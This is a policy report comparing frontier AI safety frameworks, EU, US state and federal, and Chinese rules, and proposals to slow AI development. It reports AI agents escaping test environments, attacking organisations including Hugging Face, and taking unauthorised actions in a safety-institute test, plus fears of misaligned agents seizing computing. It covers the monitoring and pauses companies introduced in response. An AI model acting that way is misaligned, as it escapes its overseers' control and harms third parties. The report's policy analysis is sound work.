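Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still contains some promises to delay, but nearly all depend on what competitors do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The last row of this table describes a case the policy leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
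|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
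| A close competitor has weak safety measures | Nothing specific |

A race is most dangerous in the last situation. Anthropic can still pause then, and it promises to "strongly consider" pausing whenever that would make its models safer. If it goes ahead partly because others are taking similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation.

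An outside reviewer must examine a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information that matters to the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge whether the company's own assessment is good enough.

The thresholds have also changed since February. For new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, version 3.0's threshold was a model that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. Anthropic's threshold now covers damage comparable to Covid-19 or worse, which makes it easier to reach, but the model must be able to take the place of rare human experts, which requires more than significant help. It is hard to say whether the threshold rose or fell overall.

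For automated AI research, a model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the ninefold example, double speed would mean 81-fold growth in a year. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it by as much. Mythos Preview was already above double speed, at about 2.7 times the earlier trend. A decision under this rule can therefore depend on what caused the acceleration, which is harder to measure than the speed.

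In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model that reaches the first of two levels, High, needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the second, Critical, needs them during development too. The framework measures biological help against the tools of 2021, so the comparison stays fixed. Meta instead asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model could seem less dangerous simply because a competitor had already released a similar one.

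In 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed about what OpenAI's own safety framework required. In February OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the release under the heading "Evading the rules". The group argued that the framework required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous. There is good reason to have somebody else interpret such rules, because a company that writes, interprets and enforces its own rule will usually win an argument about what it means.

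Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated machine learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Stelling and colleagues praised it for explaining why each level calls for a certain degree of security against theft, but it lists many other measures only as steps the company "may" take. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leadership can overrule the group.

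### How the frameworks score

Stelling and her co-authors, from the non-profit SaferAI, compared all twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

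The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The table shows the five companies that also appear in the Future of Life Institute's index, where seven experts graded safety frameworks separately from other practices.

| Company | Overall score, 2025 | Governance score, 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ |
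| Meta | 21% | 15% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D |

SaferAI chose a deliberately ambitious standard from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what is necessary. A fairer benchmark may be 54%, which a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. That is three times the median score, and reaching it requires only promises that at least one company has already made.

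The scores rate companies' written frameworks, so a company can score well while breaking detailed promises, or badly because its framework is vague, even if its habits are good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which still contained the pledge to pause.

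Companies scored lowest on setting the figures that a safety margin depends on. No company stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. None came close to setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as blocking 99% of attempts to get dangerous help. Without such figures, nobody can calculate whether a threshold leaves a large enough margin. Even on halting development when safeguards fall short, the best four companies scored only 50%.

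### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

According to a caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them under competitive pressure. METR did find capability thresholds in nine of 12 frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI), but it counted every company that had thresholds, whether or not the company later changed them.

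The second half of the caption resembles a finding in the Future of Life Institute's index, whose reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". That finding is about four companies' pledges to pause, which a company can weaken without changing any threshold. The caption may have combined the two findings.

xAI could be a fifth case. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Strictly speaking, xAI abandoned a proposal, since the thresholds had never been in force, but the timing is hard to defend.

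On this evidence, four companies weakened a promise, or five if xAI is counted. This is fewer than nine, but the four include the three with the highest overall grades in the index. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement on the subject that the institute organised. However, the changes to the pledges are on record, and Anthropic confirms that it changed its own.

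### What competition does to a voluntary margin

The companies have mostly kept the promises they could keep without stopping development. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections although it was unsure it needed them, and has promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It gave up the promises that could have forced it to stop development, including one to protect its most advanced models against theft by foreign states. It now only recommends that protection for the whole industry.

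For example, suppose breaking a public promise would cost a company $1 billion in lost trust, customers and staff. A filter would cost $100 million and wouldn't delay any release, so the company would build it. A stronger safeguard would delay its next model by three months. That would cost $300 million if competitors waited too, and the company would keep its promise. But it would cost $2 billion if they carried on and took its customers, and the company would then break the promise or, more probably, rewrite it first.

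Publishing a framework can make it harder for a company to break a promise, because journalists, employees and customers can see what it said it would do. Publication is less effective if the company can rewrite the text without explanation, and Stelling and her colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker with no clear justification. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with every version, which is how outsiders know about the lost buffer and the late tests. If a company revised its framework without announcing the changes, outsiders could find them only if somebody had kept the old version.

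Some companies are also more cautious than their frameworks require. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026 because of its skill at cyberattacks, a danger that version 3.0 of its policy doesn't cover. Later in the year it postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Such decisions can reduce danger as much as keeping a promise would, but outsiders can't rely on them because the company can decide differently next time.

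Voluntary margins also do not cover developers who never adopted them. Six companies that promised frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, including the French developer Mistral, had not published them by the end of 2025. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made that promise. If one of these companies releases a model with the same dangerous ability and no safeguards, a saboteur can use that model instead, however wide a margin other companies keep.

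## What precaution do AI laws require?

A law can bind developers that never promised a safety margin and punish those that break a promise. The European Union and California have laws in force for frontier models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreements. Only the EU calls for a safety margin by name, in a code that companies can choose not to sign.

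### The margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

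Recital 7 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists don't yet have the data to assess fully. It therefore calls for companies to extrapolate from current trends in AI research and adoption when they look for systemic risks, so they can't ignore a danger merely because today's models don't pose it.

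The procedure in the main text is stricter. A company has to complete it at least once before it puts a model on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks. The Code names four that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
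3. Compare the model with risk tiers that the company has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
4. Add a safety margin and decide whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1).
5. Go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it is (Measure 4.2). Otherwise the company must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

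Step 5 also applies when the company can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. This makes the Code's rule stricter than an ordinary threshold, which has no effect until a model crosses it.

The safety margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The danger may grow after the assessment, for instance if the model improves. The assessment may be wrong, since testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability or similar assessments may have been inaccurate before. The safeguards may fail because somebody gets around them or switches them off.

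Suppose the company in the water case sets a tier at 60 tasks, and its model completes 43. Under the Code, the company must also count the tasks it expects later improvements to add and those it thinks its testers may have missed. If these are 8 and 6, it should treat the model as able to complete 57. That is still below the tier, but one more upgrade would probably take the model over it.

The third uncertainty is harder to express in terms of tasks. If the company's argument for release depends on a filter that blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, the company has to consider whether the risk would still be acceptable if the filter blocked only 90 and let through ten times as many.

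The Code doesn't give a formula or a minimum size for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. Two companies with the same test results could therefore choose different margins and reach opposite decisions. A fixed number would have prevented this, but nobody knows the right number for most of these dangers, and the drafters would have had to choose one for models that didn't exist yet.

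### What companies have to tell the regulator

A company that follows the Code has to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including what the safety margin is. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and how the company decided to go ahead. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report at least every six months.

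These requirements put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread statement did, but the developer has to prove less. It must justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it writes itself.

A company can also release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. People may therefore already be using the model if the AI Office finds the safety margin too small.

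The public sees less than the AI Office. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. Outsiders may therefore learn that a company applied a safety margin but not how large it was.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

The Code creates no legal obligations of its own, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. It offers one way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign get a simpler compliance process, in which the AI Office concentrates on whether they follow the Code. Other companies have to show another way that they meet the Act's requirements. The Act itself doesn't mention a safety margin.

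The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Meta must still assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it can argue that it has met this duty without a safety margin. The AI Office could reply that an assessment that makes no allowance for error is inadequate, and no court has decided the question.

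Under the Code, any signatory with a systemic-risk model must write a framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and record how and why it changes the text. These duties go beyond voluntary promises such as the one Mistral made in Seoul, which it had not kept by the end of 2025. A company can still weaken its framework, but the AI Office will find out.

### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁵.

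If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, ten thousand such chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $14 million, which many companies could afford.

When they finished their work, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs warned about this in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Code. They had drafted the safety chapter on the assumption that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and consider criteria besides computing power.

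France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Nine months later, it had still not committed to changing it, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

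An outdated threshold burdens small companies and weakens supervision, because the same staff must oversee more companies. The chairs recommended a staff of 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. That would be about seven people per company if the threshold covered 15 companies, but only one if it covered 100.

Because the EU defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models of the day, raising the threshold can exempt older models that are still dangerous. A model that could help a saboteur break into a water plant can still do so after a better model appears. The usual defence of a moving threshold is that plant operators will by then have had time to fix the flaws that the older model can find. This is plausible for maintained software, but much less so for control systems that nobody has updated in years. It also doesn't hold for biological weapons, because defences against them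 improve slowly.

### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026 an AI agent powered by two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. It is unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the models were supposed to be in closed test environments and the companies had not released them.

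The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that the EU AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that, according to people familiar with the Commission's plans, the escapes might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The AI Act can be read either way on whether its obligations apply before a model is on the market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point. But under one of its recitals, general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties by themselves, so the exemption is probably the stronger argument.

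The Code calls for companies to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. That covers early versions of a future product reasonably well, but it is harder to apply to a model that a company never intends to sell and uses only to speed up its own research. Such a model may be more capable than anything on the market, and it could be stolen or escape from its test environment. The EU's rules could therefore cover a company's weaker models but not its most dangerous one.

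### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began.

The AI Office can request documents, test models and order corrections, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A recall would be as drastic as the minister's order in the water case, but the Commission would be acting under a published law, and the company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

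In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, a preliminary step before formal proceedings, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said this set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including some from China, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission sent them guidance on outside testing at the same time. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to a larger group.

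On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had submitted reports but that she still lacked a complete picture, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She said the Commission sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their agents were doing.

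Her second complaint is about a weakness in the Code's reporting rules. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and serious damage to critical infrastructure within two. Both periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that monitors its models poorly may therefore have less to report than a careful one.

Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, and that these could start that month or in January. The Commission had not yet fined anyone or recalled a model under these rules, though four months is too short a time to conclude that it won't. Until it rejects at least one company's safety margin, developers have little idea how small a margin it will accept.

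The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. A regulator that relies entirely on a company's test results can check how the company calculated its safety margin, but not whether the results behind that calculation are correct.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, a category based on how a system is used rather than how capable its model is. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for systems used in fields such as employment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery will now apply from 2 August 2028.

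The duties for general-purpose models were not delayed, so a company that sells an advanced model able to find flaws in water plant software must already manage the model's systemic risks. A company that sells a specialised AI system to control the plant's pumps, however, has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it leaves a gap in protection at the plant.

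The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. The Office can carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a violation continues.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have annual revenue above $500 million.

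According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), developers' main duties under the law are to publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

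SB 53 mainly makes a company's own promises enforceable, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, as an analysis by the California Legislature explains. The law doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet or require a safety margin. If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. This rule would have exposed the unexplained changes that Stelling and her colleagues found in some frameworks, but it wouldn't have prevented them.

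California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They don't have to stop using the model if the assessment is alarming, but state officials may learn about a dangerous internal model that the EU's rules don't cover.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A fine of that size wouldn't change the decision of the company in the earlier example, which would lose $1 billion by breaking a promise and $2 billion by keeping it. If the company had an annual turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, and keeping the promise would be cheaper if the chance of such a fine was above two thirds. Small penalties can still matter when a violation damages a company's reputation, but then the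 publicity deters the company more than the fine does.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

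Hochul had a point, since a company can't easily tell in advance what a court will consider unreasonable. But the legislature could have made the ban more specific, for instance by requiring companies to set measurable tiers with a margin, as the EU's Code does. The final law requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It also lets the state's financial regulator make rules, which might eventually require more detail. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

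Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or put pressure on the states in some other way.

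### The White House order and accord

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order to set up a voluntary system in which the government could examine frontier models before public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the order as an apparent response to the cybersecurity risks of such models. Testing before release can prevent harm that would otherwise be reported only after it happened. But because the system is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

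The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

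On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting their controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review whether they are complying with the accord.

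The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and standards.

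Without agreed thresholds, an auditor can establish whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but not whether they are good enough. For example, a filter intended to block 90% of dangerous requests passes if it blocks 90% of them. The accord does require companies to fix the problems that outside auditors find, and several companies' frameworks lacked outside auditing. But the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must delay a release, so a safety margin has no threshold to be measured from.

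### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three bills with stronger rules, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

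Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could therefore stop a model without applying a fixed standard. That makes the law flexible, but developers would find the regulator's decisions harder to predict or contest.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to obtain approval before release, as drug manufacturers must. The EU's Code instead lets a company decide whether its model is acceptable, though the regulator may object. As at the FDA, the speed of approval under Schiff's bill would depend heavily on how many reviewers the regulator could hire.

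The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see internal models that EU regulators might hear about only after an accident. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for developers to release several new generations of models.

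### China's tiered approach

China regulates generative AI mainly through the services that companies offer to the public. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, which leaves a gap for internal models much like the one in EU law.

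The measures call for stricter supervision of riskier services. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which is guidance and not law, suggests grading the risk of systems by what they are used for, how capable they are, and how widely they are used. A fairly simple model could rank high if it controlled water pumps for a large city, whereas the EU's tiers for systemic risk depend mainly on the model's capabilities.

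China has also set numerical standards for safeguards. None of the company frameworks that Stelling and her colleagues scored came close to doing this. Under the technical standard TC260-003 (2024), providers must test a service with at least 300 questions that it should refuse. The service must refuse at least 95% of these, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions. Much of the forbidden content is political, so the standard barely addresses catastrophic risk. But it shows that a regulator can set limits on unnecessary refusals as well as on dangerous answers. The pass marks don't allow for sampling error, so a service that refuses exactly 285 of 300 questions passes, although its true refusal rate could easily be 93%.

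### The rules side by side

| Measure | What triggers the duty | Who must show what | Margin required? | Who can stop a model | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | The developer justifies to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable | Yes, for signatories | The developer or the Commission | The Act is; the Code is voluntary |
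| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer publishes its framework and follows it | No | The developer | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | No | The developer | From 1 January 2027 |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | A planned release, if the developer takes part | The developer lets the government examine the model | No | The developer | No |
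| White House accord | A company's signature | The company has its controls checked by an internal team and an outside auditor | No | The developer | No |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Development or release of an advanced model | The developer submits to evaluation and, under MONITOR, obtains approval | Not settled | A new federal regulator | Not yet law |
| China's rules for generative AI | Offering an influential service to the public | The provider passes a security assessment and registers | No, only fixed pass marks | The developer or the authorities | Yes, apart from the 2025 framework |

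No US measure in force explicitly allows a government agency to block a model because its safety margin is too small. A federal agency that wanted to stop a release would have to look for authority in a law written for another purpose, or persuade the company to hold the model back.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide whom to regulate. Critics object that the laws are meant to address what a model can do, but compute measures the effort that went into it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

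Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model, and that power made a large difference to the results of the simulated cyberattack that Anterola and her colleagues discuss.

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models, identifying these companies by a feature such as their annual spending on AI research and development. Governments already supervise banks this way. Regulators look at how the whole institution manages risk, because checking each loan separately would miss many of the ways a bank can fail.

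Basing a company's duties on how much it spends has a clear advantage for internal models. If the duties apply once a company spends, say, $1 billion a year on AI research, they cover the models that only its staff can use, even if it never releases them, as well as its security and tests. The regulator also wouldn't have to revise the threshold whenever engineers found a more efficient way to train a model. Small companies and university researchers would stay outside the rules even if cheaper chips let them train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

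A small company can build a dangerous model, particularly by starting from a larger company's open-weight model or training on its outputs, and a spending threshold might miss that company. California's revenue test has the same weakness because it exempts developers with little revenue from the strictest duties, however capable their models are. A company could also try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several firms, though California's law counts affiliates' revenue for this reason.

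The objection to compute thresholds is strongest when a law uses compute to decide whether a model is dangerous. The EU's system mostly uses compute to decide which developers have to run the tests, then uses capability tiers to decide what safeguards a model needs. A regulator needs a simple way to choose those developers before it has any test results. Compute is useful for this because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

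Spending could serve the same purpose and would cover internal models better. Neither measure would reliably identify the next DeepSeek, so the regulator also needs the power to add a developer or model to the list on other evidence. The AI Act gives the Commission such a power over models below the threshold, but the Commission has to notice the model first. The Code's drafters thought the AI Office lacked the capacity to monitor new developments and recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

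## Should precaution include slowing AI development?

The EU's Code and the American state laws let companies decide how fast to develop AI, as long as they manage or report the risks. In 2026, several of those companies began to argue for limiting the speed of development. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it more narrowly as controlling when developers in a given country build AIs above a specified level of capability.

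Slowing AI development adds a safety margin measured in time. The developer in the earlier example put its trigger about 21 points below the level at which experts expected harm. If models gain 3 points a month, they cross that gap in seven months. They take fourteen months at half that rate and three and a half at double. The extra time helps only if people use it to fix flaws or learn something, so a company that slows its safety work along with everything else ends up no better prepared.

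### Four ways to slow down

Proposals to slow AI differ mainly in what starts the delay and what ends it.

| Form | What starts it | What ends it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after an incident | Something goes wrong | The company believes it has fixed the cause | OpenAI's two-week training pause |
| Waiting period between models | A company finishes a new frontier model | A set number of days passes | Anthropic's 14 days |
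| Capability limit tied to safeguards | Models reach an agreed level | Developers show that their safeguards are sufficient | Altman and Brockman's proposal |
| Ban | A law takes effect | The legislature repeals it | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

A pause after an incident is the easiest measure to justify, but it comes too late to provide a safety margin. A waiting period is predictable because it starts automatically, but it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones. A capability limit can distinguish between them if the measurements are good. A ban requires no judgement about when safeguards are good enough, so it gives developers no reward for building good ones. However severe, a ban can still be a precautionary measure if a legislature debates it openly and courts can review it.

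### The training pauses and the employees' statement

In June 2026, before that summer's incidents, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. It warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. According to Scientific American, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. Leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

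About a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. One version lists 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August there were more than 1,300, according to Fist and Khan's *should we pace ai self improvement*.

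*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) described the statement as a call to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more accurately describes it as a request for the ability to slow down later. This helps explain its wide support, since people could sign it without believing that AI development should slow down now.

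OpenAI paused some of its own work the following month. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that on 7 August it stopped the work on its unreleased Astra model that did not yet meet new security requirements. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for its latest deployment models. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

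Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies used the time to tighten their controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in time. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

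These pauses were precautions against a repeat, but outsiders had little way of checking them. Reuters couldn't find out when OpenAI's two-week pause had begun. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, mentions a pause in training and evaluation "in September", which was after the company had announced the two-week pause. This may have been a second pause, or the month may be wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

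### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the Hugging Face breach had shown Amodei what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

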